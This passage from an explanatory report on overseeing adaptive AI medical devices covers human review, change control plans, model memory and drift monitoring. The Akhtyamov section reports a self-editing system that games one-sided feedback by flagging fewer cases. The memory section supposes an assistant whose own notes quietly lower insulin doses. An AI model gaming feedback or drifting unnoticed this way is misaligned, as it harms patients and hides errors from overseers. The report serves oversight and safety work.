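The number of orders in the last rule determines how low an error rate it can establish. If the assistant makes no serious error in *n* independent orders, the upper 95% confidence limit for its serious error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 orders without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. At 500 orders a day, a rate of 0.1% means one serious error every two days on average.

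A stopping rule has a similar weakness. Suppose the hospital returns to full approval if the assistant makes at least two serious errors in 1,000 orders. The rule would stop the release 96% of the time if the true error rate were 0.5%, and 26% of the time if it were 0.1%. A hospital that considers 0.1% acceptable would therefore often stop unnecessarily. The hospital must also count the errors that doctors correct. If it counts only those that reach patients, the assistant will look safer under approval than it would be without it.

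### Why limits on single actions are not enough

Several permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. A clinician using UpDoc can choose an interval between increases of 3 to 10 days. Ten increases of 20%, one every three days, would multiply the dose by

*1.2¹⁰ = 6.2*,

so that 20 units became 124 within a month. This could happen only if the readings stayed high throughout, perhaps because of a faulty meter. UpDoc also has the clinician's maximum dose, which limits the total however many small steps lead up to it.

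The hospital assistant also needs a limit on total insulin over time. With only a limit of 10 units per order, it could give 30 units in three hours while the first dose was still working. A better rule would cap the total over any four hours. That cap might still be too high for a patient who has stopped eating, and it would not include insulin that another program had ordered unless the two programs kept a shared total.

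Other sequences can lead to an error even though every action is permitted and every dose is ordinary and within the limits. Suppose the assistant estimates how much a patient ate and writes the estimate in the record. In its next session, it reads the estimate, treats it as a nurse's observation and calculates a dose from it. To prevent this error, the software would have to track where each piece of information came from.

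Testing every sequence of tool calls is impractical. A system with eight tools has 262,144 possible sequences of six calls, without counting the different data it might send to each tool. A plan therefore has to limit totals and information flows as well as individual actions.

### Limits outside the model

A language model may fail to follow a written instruction, such as "never order more than 10 units", because the instruction is only another input. Developers can put an ordinary program between the model and the hospital's systems. The program blocks any order above 10 units, and it can also keep a running total and check for a doctor's signature. Engineers can test the program separately from the model, and retraining the model does not change it.

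Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It turns a user's request into a fixed sequence of steps, labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy. On tasks such as handling email and bank payments, a system with CaMeL completed 77% with security guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. The guarantees concern hidden instructions and forbidden data flows, not clinical mistakes, and the tasks were not medical.

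An outside program also depends on the values it receives. If a patient says their glucose is 115 and the conversational part of an app records 215, even a reliable calculator may raise the dose when it should not. A limit of 20% would make that mistake less harmful but would not reveal it. FDA's documents on UpDoc report successful usability tests, but no error rate for spoken entries.

### When people check less

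A required signature limits autonomy only if the person signing checks the order. Effective autonomy is the autonomy a system has in practice, which depends on how carefully people check it and may differ from the autonomy stated on its label. If people check less carefully, effective autonomy can rise without any change to the software.

Suppose the insulin assistant gets 40 of every 1,000 orders wrong and doctors catch 90% of those errors, so four wrong orders reach patients. If doctors come to trust the assistant and catch only 45%, 22 reach patients. If an update then cuts the assistant's errors to 20, 11 still reach patients, almost three times as many as at the start. A better model can therefore leave patients worse off if its reliability makes doctors less careful.

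In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study is direct evidence that people can fail to catch a system's mistakes, but it did not follow the radiologists over months of use.

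Long use of AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

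The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the result may not apply to trainees. The study also did not measure how carefully doctors review an AI system's output. It is evidence about what may happen when the system is off, which matters for any plan that relies on doctors taking over after a failure.

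Hospitals can look for declining review in their own records, but the usual measures are ambiguous. Time spent on each order may fall because doctors have stopped reading or because they have learned where to look, and an open screen does not prove that anyone is reading it. Doctors may edit fewer suggestions because they check less or because the suggestions have improved. Overrides, where the doctor rejects an order, have the same problem:

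| | Wrong orders per 1,000 | Wrong orders overridden | Wrong orders reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| The assistant improves | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Doctors check less | 40 | 18 | 22 |

Overrides halve in both of the later cases, but harm falls in one and rises more than fivefold in the other. Real override counts are even harder to interpret, because doctors also reject some correct orders.

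A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them doctors catch. The program outside the model could cancel any planted order that a doctor signs, so it never reaches a patient. Planted errors take up doctors' time and may make them distrust good suggestions. Doctors who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual. A small test is also imprecise. If doctors catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

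With such a test, a plan could make the assistant's autonomy depend on how well doctors review its work. It might require the assistant to go back to suggesting doses instead of placing orders whenever a hospital's doctors catch fewer than 80% of the planted errors. The maker would then restrict the device because its users had changed, even though the software still performed exactly as it did at authorization.

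## Whether a plan can cover prompts, memory and third-party models

The limits on doses, tools and approvals described above rely on the maker knowing which software it has tested, but a maker that builds on a language model often cannot be sure. The insulin assistant's doses depend on another company's model, instructions the maker rewrites, documents the hospital uploads and notes the assistant stores. A change to any of these can alter a dose, and only some of these changes come from the maker.

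### Five layers of a language-model device

The table divides the assistant into layers. The bounds in the last column are hypothetical.

| Layer | Who changes it | Does a change get a version number? | A bound that a plan could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The company that supplies it (the vendor) | Usually, if the vendor announces the change | One named version; a successor must pass every test used for authorization |
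| Prompts and workflow (standing instructions and the order of steps) | The maker | Yes, if the maker manages them like program code | Wording of explanations may change; dose rules and warnings may not |
| Retrieved documents, such as the hospital's insulin protocol | The hospital | Often only a date | Approved sources, a named owner and a fixed set of test questions after each change |
| Settings, such as how much the answers vary | The maker, sometimes the hospital or the vendor | Only if someone records them | A permitted range for each setting |
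| Memory | The assistant, during use | No | Limits on what it stores, how much and for how long |

Prompts are the easiest layer to edit, and a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose doctors complain that the assistant's explanations are too long, and the maker adds "Answer in no more than 40 words" to the prompt. The doses stay the same, so the accuracy tests give the same results, but the assistant may now leave out the warning that a dose assumes the patient will eat lunch.

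Running each test case once would not be enough to check such an edit, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the edited assistant gives a dangerous answer to one case in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 64% in 20 runs and 95% in 60. According to Innolitics, the tests that FDA has proposed for generative devices include repeated runs, paraphrased questions and reordered inputs.

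The maker may never see a change to the documents an assistant retrieves. If a hospital adopts a new insulin protocol with a lower glucose target, the assistant will suggest larger doses there than at other hospitals with the same software version. If someone leaves the old protocol in the folder, the assistant may retrieve either one.

Changes to different layers also interact. For example, a long new protocol may make the model less likely to follow an instruction elsewhere in the prompt. If each of the five layers has an old and a new version, there are 32 possible combinations. Testing each change by itself covers five of them and leaves untested the 26 in which two or more layers have changed.

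### What delegates told the MHRA

The UK's regulator, the MHRA, discussed these layers with outside experts at a workshop on February 11, 2026. The workshop was part of the MHRA's AI Airlock, a program that uses real products to explore regulatory problems. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the views of delegates from industry, clinical practice, regulation, academia and technology. The PHG Foundation, which helped run the workshop, led the drafting. The MHRA published these views as workshop findings, not as its own policy.

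The delegates considered three products:

- *NHS Safe Summarisation* uses a language model to summarize patients' records for clinicians in the National Health Service (NHS).
- *Dermosight*, made by DeepX AI, helps to triage patients in pharmacies who have skin lesions that might be cancer.
- *Eye2Gene* combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. It is still a research product.

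The delegates also tried out a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant enough to need reassessment. Its three stages cover the intended purpose, the change to the product and the likely impact. They concluded that the size of a technical change does not determine its significance. An apparently minor change to the screen, such as one that shifts a decimal point, can create a serious risk.

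They considered each layer of the summarization tool separately. They thought that prompt refinements and minor workflow adjustments might fit in a plan, if the maker documents them and performance stays within bounds set in advance. They considered a new version of the foundation model riskier and, in most cases, outside a plan. They thought that adding trusted documents could improve the product but would probably still need a structured evaluation. That evaluation would have to check summaries for invented facts, missing clinical information and misplaced emphasis.

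This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but a maker could misuse it. Changing "prepare an order for the doctor to sign" to "place the order" is a short edit to a prompt, but it raises the insulin assistant's autonomy by two or three steps. So a plan that permits prompt edits also needs to restrict their effects.

Delegates held that a maker should not use a plan for a change that nobody can adequately monitor, although the UK has not defined a minimum standard of monitoring. This condition would exclude memory that leaves no record and model updates that the vendor does not announce. It is also hard to meet for rare diseases, because each clinic sees few patients and the genetic test that could confirm or refute an Eye2Gene prediction may take a long time.

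Delegates strongly agreed that makers should track cumulative change. They gave the example of a series of small adjustments to how a program presents its output, which could gradually lead clinicians to rely less on their own judgement. They wanted a plan to define how the maker tracks successive updates, which measures it uses, and when the total effect requires reassessment. They did not settle how much change turns a device into a new product.

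The delegates also wanted plans to define when a maker returns to an earlier version, or to working without AI. They warned that working without AI may be unrealistic once a hospital has reorganized its staff around the software. If a device has memory, the notes that the newer version wrote would remain after a return to an earlier version, so the plan would have to specify whether the earlier version may read them.

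### Memory changes before anyone can test it

Under a plan, the maker describes, builds and tests a change before releasing it. Memory doesn't follow this order, because a note can affect the assistant's advice as soon as the assistant stores it, before anyone can test it. If a hospital has 200 patients on insulin and the assistant stores three notes a day about each, its memory changes 600 times a day.

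FDA's quality rules for manufacturers have a similar gap. Lenz pointed out that they require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, but a generative device may drift without any separate modification. Lenz thought these rules might need updating too.

At an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, an FDA official asked how specific a plan for an adaptive algorithm can be in describing modifications, and what boundaries could define the range of automatic updates. The official also asked how makers should monitor a device that adapts differently at each hospital, and how they should keep its label current when changes happen automatically. FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, which sets no policy, leaves much of this open. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports FDA's view that plans may help with certain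 changes to generative devices, but that makers may find such changes difficult to specify fully in advance.

Makers cannot easily avoid the problem by leaving memory out. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) defines a medical agent as a system with six modules, including memory. The agent never observes the patient's condition directly. It estimates the condition from images, reports and tool results, and memory carries that estimate forward, so an error in memory can become the starting point for later decisions. The paper describes agents that improve through their own clinical use as an aspiration, but stored notes can change the advice of a less advanced assistant too.

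### Is a stored note an input or part of the device?

FDA's distinction between locked and continually learning models depends on whether use changes the output for the same input. The assistant is locked if its notes count as input, because use then changes only what it receives. If the notes count as part of the device, the assistant learns continually, because a patient seen after a month of use may get different advice from a patient with identical measurements seen before it.

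The argument for treating notes as input is that hospital software receives new information every day, and nobody considers a new blood test a change to the device. The maker has validated a design that stores and retrieves notes, and adding notes doesn't change that design. Treating every note as a change to the device would make memory almost impossible to sell. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, made a broader argument of this kind in a letter to FDA, warning that rules designed for physical devices could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and undermine behaviour that depends on context.

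The comparison with a blood test has a weakness, however. A laboratory produces the blood test, whereas the assistant writes its own notes and later treats them as evidence. Suppose a patient needs 20 units of insulin, and the doctor rejects the suggestion as too high. The assistant stores a note and lowers its next suggestion by 5%. After six such rejections, it suggests

*20 × 0.95⁶ = 14.7 units*.

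No step exceeds one unit, so the decline is easy to miss. The doctor may eventually accept the lower dose, and the assistant could record this as confirmation that the dose is right. Tests before release could not have revealed the problem because the memory was empty then.

The strength of each argument depends on what the note contains. "Skips lunch on dialysis days" is a fact about one patient, like an entry in the medical record, and can reasonably count as input. "This doctor rejects large doses" affects the assistant's advice for new patients, as additional training would. A plan could treat facts about individual patients as part of normal operation, and either prohibit general lessons or regulate them as continued learning. To enforce this, the maker would probably need to make the assistant use a form with fixed fields, because a free-text note can easily mix the two.

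If general lessons were regulated as continued learning, the maker would not need a new submission for each one. The workshop's delegates worried that continuous training might count as a constant series of significant changes. A plan could avoid that by authorizing the learning process and its limits instead of each result. FDA's guidance on automatic and local updates and the EU AI Act's exemption for continued learning could both permit this. The maker would still have to describe what the system may learn, which is much easier for a few defined fields than for free text.

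### Limits on what a device remembers

For the insulin assistant, a plan could contain limits such as these, all of them hypothetical:

| Limit | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Meals, symptoms and reactions to insulin, each with its source; nothing about clinicians | Learning a doctor's habits |
| Size | At most 20 notes per patient | Too many combinations to test |
| Expiry | A note lapses after 14 days unless a nurse confirms it | Outdated information |
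| Reset | A pharmacist can clear a patient's notes, but an archived copy remains | Errors that keep influencing advice |
| Separation | Notes about one patient are unavailable when the assistant advises on another | Breaches of privacy and lessons that spread between patients |
| Effect | Notes may change a dose by at most 10% without a doctor's approval | Small changes that add up |
| Retesting | Repeat the original tests every three months with copies of real memories | Problems that appear only after long use |

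Limiting the size of the assistant's memory makes testing easier. If the assistant reads five notes at a time, a memory of 200 notes contains about 2.5 billion possible sets. A memory of 20 notes contains 15,504, few enough for the maker to test a meaningful sample.

To enforce the limit on effect, an ordinary program outside the model could get two suggested doses from it, one calculated with the patient's notes and one without. If they differed by more than 10%, the program would ask a doctor to decide. In the example above, it would do this if the suggestion fell below 18 units. It should not automatically use the higher dose, because the notes might contain a good reason for a large reduction, such as a dangerous fall in glucose the night before. The program would also need to run the comparison several times.

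For the retesting, the maker could copy memories that are a day, a month and a year old, remove the patients' identities and run the original test cases with each. If performance falls as the memory gets older, the results would show how soon the notes should expire.

Under the delegates' condition about monitoring, the hospital or the maker should also keep the exact notes that the model received for each suggestion. Without them, nobody could later determine whether a wrong dose came from the model, the protocol or a note that has since expired. A reset can destroy the same evidence, so the example keeps an archived copy. The archive contains sensitive patient information and needs its own protection.

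### Systems that edit themselves from a fixed list

Some experimental systems go beyond storing notes and rewrite their own instructions. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a way to keep such changes reviewable. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system may edit only its "harness", meaning its instructions, its use of tools and how its steps fit together. Each edit must pass a test, and before using it the system must record it in a log that reveals tampering.

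The simulated task was credit screening, not medicine. A program checked applicants and either flagged each case for review or cleared it. Partway through, the rule for which cases to flag changed, so the program began to raise too many false alarms. To adapt, it could move a threshold by a set amount, or add or remove one category of cases. If those edits kept failing, it could replace the whole check with the other one in a two-check library.

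An edit passed only if it met two conditions on past cases:

- It significantly reduced the kind of error that had prompted it.
- It turned no more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones.

In 90 runs, the system proposed 7,449 edits and 144 passed. None of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov compared these results with those of a simpler rule, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Under that rule, the system adopted 309 harmful edits, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs, it missed 79.7% of those cases on average, although it raised no more false alarms than a perfectly updated program.

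The simpler rule failed because the feedback was one-sided. Reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they noticed nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. The system could reduce the visible errors most easily by flagging fewer cases. The insulin assistant would learn from similarly one-sided feedback. A doctor's rejection of a large dose is recorded at once, but the harm from a small dose appears hours later and may have other explanations.

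Akhtyamov's design would fit the structure of a change control plan. The list of permitted edits corresponds to the description of modifications, the test to the modification protocol, and the log to the maker's records. But the design depends on people keeping the test up to date. When the past cases still had answers based on the old rule, the test rejected every edit, including correct ones. Someone first had to write the new rule as a program and apply it to those cases. Similarly, if a hospital changed its glucose targets, experts would have to rescore the assistant's past cases before it could adapt. A strict test can also block improvements. When the rule change was most complex, the 0.5% limit rejected the correct replacement in half the runs.

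These results show that the test could select good edits from a small set, but the simulation did not test whether a language model could propose good ones. It used synthetic data and a random search instead of a language model, and the library always contained the right replacement. A language model that could write any instruction would have far more ways to pass the test by luck. The design also offers no protection if the vendor changes the model underneath the harness.

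### When the vendor changes the model

Arnold & Porter reports that FDA distinguishes three sources of change in generative devices: the device maker's own updates, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the foundation model's developer. If the foundation model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can change it without the hospital or the device maker installing anything.

The usual precaution is **version pinning**, in which the maker's software requests a specific version of the model instead of the newest one. This prevents automatic upgrades, but the maker still relies on the vendor's promise not to change the pinned version. That promise has to cover more than the weights. Hall Render notes that a foundation model can affect which requests a device refuses, its content policies and the format of its output. If the vendor tightened a content filter, the assistant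 might refuse to discuss an insulin overdose. If the format changed, a program that reads the dose from the model's answer might pick up the wrong number.

The maker has more control if it can download the weights and run the model itself. It can then keep the same version indefinitely and compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it hasn't changed. But it has to supply the computers and security, and it gets later improvements only if it installs them.

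A hosted version, by contrast, is available only until the vendor retires it, and then the maker has to switch models. This is a problem if, as the delegates thought, a new version mostly falls outside a plan. Suppose the vendor gives 90 days' notice and the maker needs six weeks to test the successor. That leaves about seven weeks, probably too few for a new 510(k). If the clearance came late, the maker would have to suspend the assistant even though the authorized version had worked well.

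Contracts can reduce this risk. Hall Render advises companies to review their contractual and technical controls for transparency, versioning, audit rights, notice of updates, service commitments, incident response and contingency planning. For the insulin assistant, a useful notice clause would cover changes to filters and default settings as well as new versions. It would also require the vendor to keep the old version available long enough for the company to test the new one and, if necessary, get it authorized. A small device company may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI vendor.

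The plan could also cover the move to a successor model. The maker can specify every test in advance even if it doesn't yet know the model, and a successor that fails would never reach patients. According to Innolitics, FDA is considering an approach in which a maker retests a modified device on the capabilities it tested before authorization, with a PCCP as one way to manage the change. The objection is that a plan has to describe specific changes, and nobody can describe a model that does not yet exist. A new model may also fail in ways that tests designed for the old one do not cover. MIM could specify in its radiotherapy plan how it would retrain its models because it controlled the data and the design, whereas the maker of the insulin assistant controls neither.

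A plan might therefore suit minor revisions with good vendor documentation better than a new generation of the model. The boundary would be hard to draw, since vendors choose the version numbers and a small increase in the number doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

In Question 24 of its discussion paper, FDA asks for ideas on handling changes that the vendor initiates. According to Covington, the agency is looking for ways makers could detect and respond to these changes, such as contracts and technical controls. In October 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unexpected change by a cloud provider. Such tests can show that behaviour has changed, but they cannot give the maker time to prepare.

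### A confidential file for foundation models

FDA has also suggested that vendors could voluntarily submit a **Foundation Model Device Master File**, a set of confidential information about a model. The vendor would then allow particular device makers to refer to the file in their own submissions. FDA's reviewers could read the file, but the device makers would not necessarily see it.

In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to an existing arrangement for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients or methods to the drug companies that buy its capsules, but FDA needs that information to assess a drug that uses them.

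According to Innolitics, FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, test results for subgroups and built-in safeguards. It also includes "update notification commitments" and whether audit logs are available. Several device makers could refer to the same file instead of each having to obtain the same information. The file would not authorize the model for medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

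The vendor's commitments to give notice matter more for managing changes than its description of the architecture, because a file that describes one version becomes outdated when the vendor releases the next. Confidentiality also means that if the vendor reports an update only to FDA, the maker may not know that it needs to retest the device. The vendor would therefore have to commit to notifying makers directly.

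The main objection is that vendors may not take part. In its question about the proposal, FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks for suggestions on making a voluntary file useful. Unlike a capsule manufacturer, which depends on drug companies for its sales, a foundation-model vendor may get only a small part of its business from medical devices. Preparing a file and keeping it current would cost the vendor money, and a list of known failures could be used against it in a lawsuit.

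Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorized, thinks openness could become a selling point for model vendors, because device makers would prefer models that make FDA's review easier. That could persuade a vendor to be more open if it wants medical customers. A device maker whose vendor doesn't want them would benefit little, and may have to infer a change in the model from how its own device behaves.

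## What inputs and outputs alone can reveal about shift

Even when a device maker's vendor announces nothing, the maker and the hospital using the device still have the device's records. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but the labels (the true answers) may take days or months to arrive. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) presents a team of AI agents that checks imaging models for lost performance and retrains them, but the agents need a label for each case they check. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that labels are often late or missing in clinics.

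Several methods look for shift without using labels. Some compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones, and others estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. Each can detect some shifts, but there are harmful changes that none of them can detect, however much data they use.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases differ by more than chance would explain. One set is a reference sample, such as cases from the device's validation, and the other contains recent cases. Measurements such as age or blood pressure can go into the test directly. An image has too many pixels for that, so a neural network first reduces it to a shorter list of numbers, called features.

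A common statistic is the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD). Let *k(a, b)* be the similarity of two cases, which is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as the features move apart. Then

*MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)*,

leaving out comparisons of a case with itself. If nothing has changed, a new case resembles the old cases as much as it resembles other new ones, and the result is close to zero. As the measure of similarity, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use

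*k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ)*,

where ‖*a − b*‖ is the distance between the two lists of features and *σ* is the median distance between cases.

Suppose the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.56, so that MMD² is 0.10. A permutation test checks whether that is large by pooling all the cases, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating MMD², say 999 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is (3 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.004. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test raises an alarm.

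The test assumes that cases are independent. The four mammograms from one examination are not, so Roschewitz and colleagues kept them together when shuffling. The test can find only changes that the features capture. A network trained to detect pneumonia learns features that suit that task and may lose others. In one chest X-ray dataset, the test used such features and failed to detect that the share of women had fallen from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. Using features from networks trained without diagnostic labels, it detected 85% of such changes on average with 250 images, and all of them with 1,000.

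Another kind of two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old cases from new. If the two sets are alike, the classifier does no better than chance on cases held back from training. With 100 old and 100 new cases held back, it would have to label at least 113 of the 200 correctly for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The hospital has to train a new classifier for every batch, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical for continuous monitoring.

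### Comparing new outputs with old ones

A test on outputs compares the model's scores on old and new cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of old cases but 55% of new ones scored below 0.2, and no other cut-off gives a bigger gap, the statistic is 0.15. With 500 cases in each set, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 0.086, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 in each set, the threshold is about 0.19, so the test does not detect the same gap. A model that scores 14 findings needs 14 tests, and the usual correction divides the *p*-value threshold by 14, from 0.05 to 0.0036.

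Outputs can also show how common a disease has become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) introduced a way to do this with any classifier, using the errors it made on old labelled cases. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, and that 26% of recent patients were flagged. If *π* is the share with pneumonia, then

*0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26*,

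so *π* is 20%. The method assumes **label shift**: the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the model also flags more patients, and the formula wrongly attributes this to pneumonia.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried these tests on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). Their model checked each X-ray for 14 findings. They ran MMD tests on image features, on the model's outputs and on both together, and tracked the model's AUC for comparison.

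When COVID-19 arrived, the AUC hardly moved, but the combined test detected the change in the X-rays after a delay. Kore and colleagues concluded that stable performance is not good evidence of stable data. The drift may not have harmed anyone, since a model can remain accurate on a changed population. But the AUC was an average over 14 findings, and in other experiments the scores for single findings moved more than the averages. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a shift could affect that software too.

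The combined test's sensitivity depended heavily on sample size. In an artificial experiment, the researchers gradually raised the proportion of men. With 4,000 images in each set, the test raised an alarm once they had replaced 40% of the recent images with images of men, but with 500 it never did. A clinic that takes 40 X-rays a day would need 100 days to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

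Drift alarms can be useful even to a hospital that checks some labels. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that reviews a fixed monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women because most of its patients are men. Suppose 8% of the alerts for men are false and 20% of those for women. The hospital would measure a false-alert rate of about 9%. If its patients shifted to 90% women, the true rate would rise to about 19%, but the hospital would still measure 9% until it changed the sample.

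### Finding out which kind of shift has happened

An alarm by itself does not tell a hospital what to do. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough, but the same adjustment can make matters worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that distinguishes a change in prevalence, a change in the images and a mixture of the two:

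1. Test both the features and the outputs for a shift.
2. If there is one, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the old cases to match that prevalence, and compare features again. If the difference disappears, prevalence explains the shift.
4. If it remains, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again to see whether prevalence has changed as well.

The procedure uses both output and feature tests because they detect different kinds of change. The output test best detected changes in prevalence, but it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women on chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while most feature tests detected at least 80%.

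On X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the procedure correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified changes of scanner or site 89% of the time with 500 images (or 250 mammography exams), and mixtures of the two 85% of the time with 1,000 images. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, and every shift was one of these three kinds. The procedure cannot identify a change in what the same image means for the patient, such as one caused by a better treatment.

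The procedure also cannot distinguish a shift caused by a new scanner from one caused by a new group of patients. Hospital records might help, but *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that the attributes that distinguish an important subgroup are often unmeasured or unidentified.

In tables of measurements, a change in patients and a fault in the data can also produce the same shift. If the average recorded glucose falls, patients may be healthier, or a new meter may read too low. The insulin assistant would handle the healthier patients correctly, but would give too little insulin if the readings were too low. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known labels, then estimates how well the model performs now and how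 much repairing the data would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A shift is harmful if it makes the model perform worse, and many shifts do not. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a test can raise an alarm over a harmless shift. They changed the features inside two public chest X-ray models only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The MMD test on features raised an alarm in all six trials, while the test on outputs never did.

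They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. Feature tests raised an alarm in 97% of these trials and output tests in 52%. The average change in the output probabilities predicted fairly well how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) would worsen. The feature tests predicted this no better than a simple average of past losses. But they were better than the output changes at predicting losses in AUC, so neither signal is a general measure of harm.

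Both models had AUCs below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.75. Two other models above that minimum gave the same result in the trials with unchanged outputs. When the researchers deliberately changed the outputs of those two models, the output test detected all four of the larger changes and the feature test detected none. A feature test is therefore not just a more sensitive output test.

Hospital records gave similarly mixed results. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When they applied MMD to the model's outputs, they detected no shift from an upgrade to the troponin test, which detects heart damage, or from differences between men and women. They did detect shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered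 two other blood tests. Measured later against labels, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease had fallen by 0.12. They detected no shift from the pandemic over the whole period, but a 14-day moving window picked it up in April 2020, so the choice of window can determine whether a hospital notices a short disruption.

Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called D3M. It produces many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures how often each version disagrees with the model. It records the highest disagreement rate on each of many batches of old cases, then raises an alarm when the highest rate on a new batch exceeds, say, 90% of the rates from the old batches. The method assumes that the versions disagree with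 the model more often where the model makes more mistakes.

On records from internal medicine wards, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little performance in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed clearly worse on older patients, and D3M and the methods it was compared with all detected the change. Detection was harder with small batches. The table shows how often four methods detected a harmful shift between hospitals in a heart disease dataset.

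| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Test on outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Classifier telling old from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |

On images of lymph node tissue, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts with 50 images, while the classifier detected 59%, so no method was best on every dataset. D3M's results on the heart data varied greatly from run to run.

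*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the first model's errors and monitors those estimates in place of the true errors. A calibrated threshold controls false alarms even if the estimates are imperfect, but the power to detect harm still depends on how accurate they are. When Badea and colleagues built a simplified version for chest X-rays, their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, too little to test the method fairly.

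### How false alarms add up

Suppose a hospital tests 50 measurements separately every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm on a given day. False alarms add up across measurements just as lucky passes do when a maker tests many updates.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but also make real shifts harder to detect. The table assumes 100 patients a day and a real shift that moves one measurement by 0.3 standard deviations.

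| Threshold for each test | Days a year with a false alarm | Chance of detecting the real shift on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 337 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 39% |
| 0.0055% | 1 | 15% |

The hospital can recover some of the lost sensitivity by pooling a week or a month of data, but the warning then comes later. It can also monitor fewer measurements, choosing those that affect the model's output most.

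These figures count only alarms that occur by chance. Real but harmless shifts, such as the rise in chest infections every winter, also cause alarms. Larger samples make those alarms more frequent because smaller differences become detectable. A very low *p*-value is strong evidence that something has changed, but it does not measure how much the change matters.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

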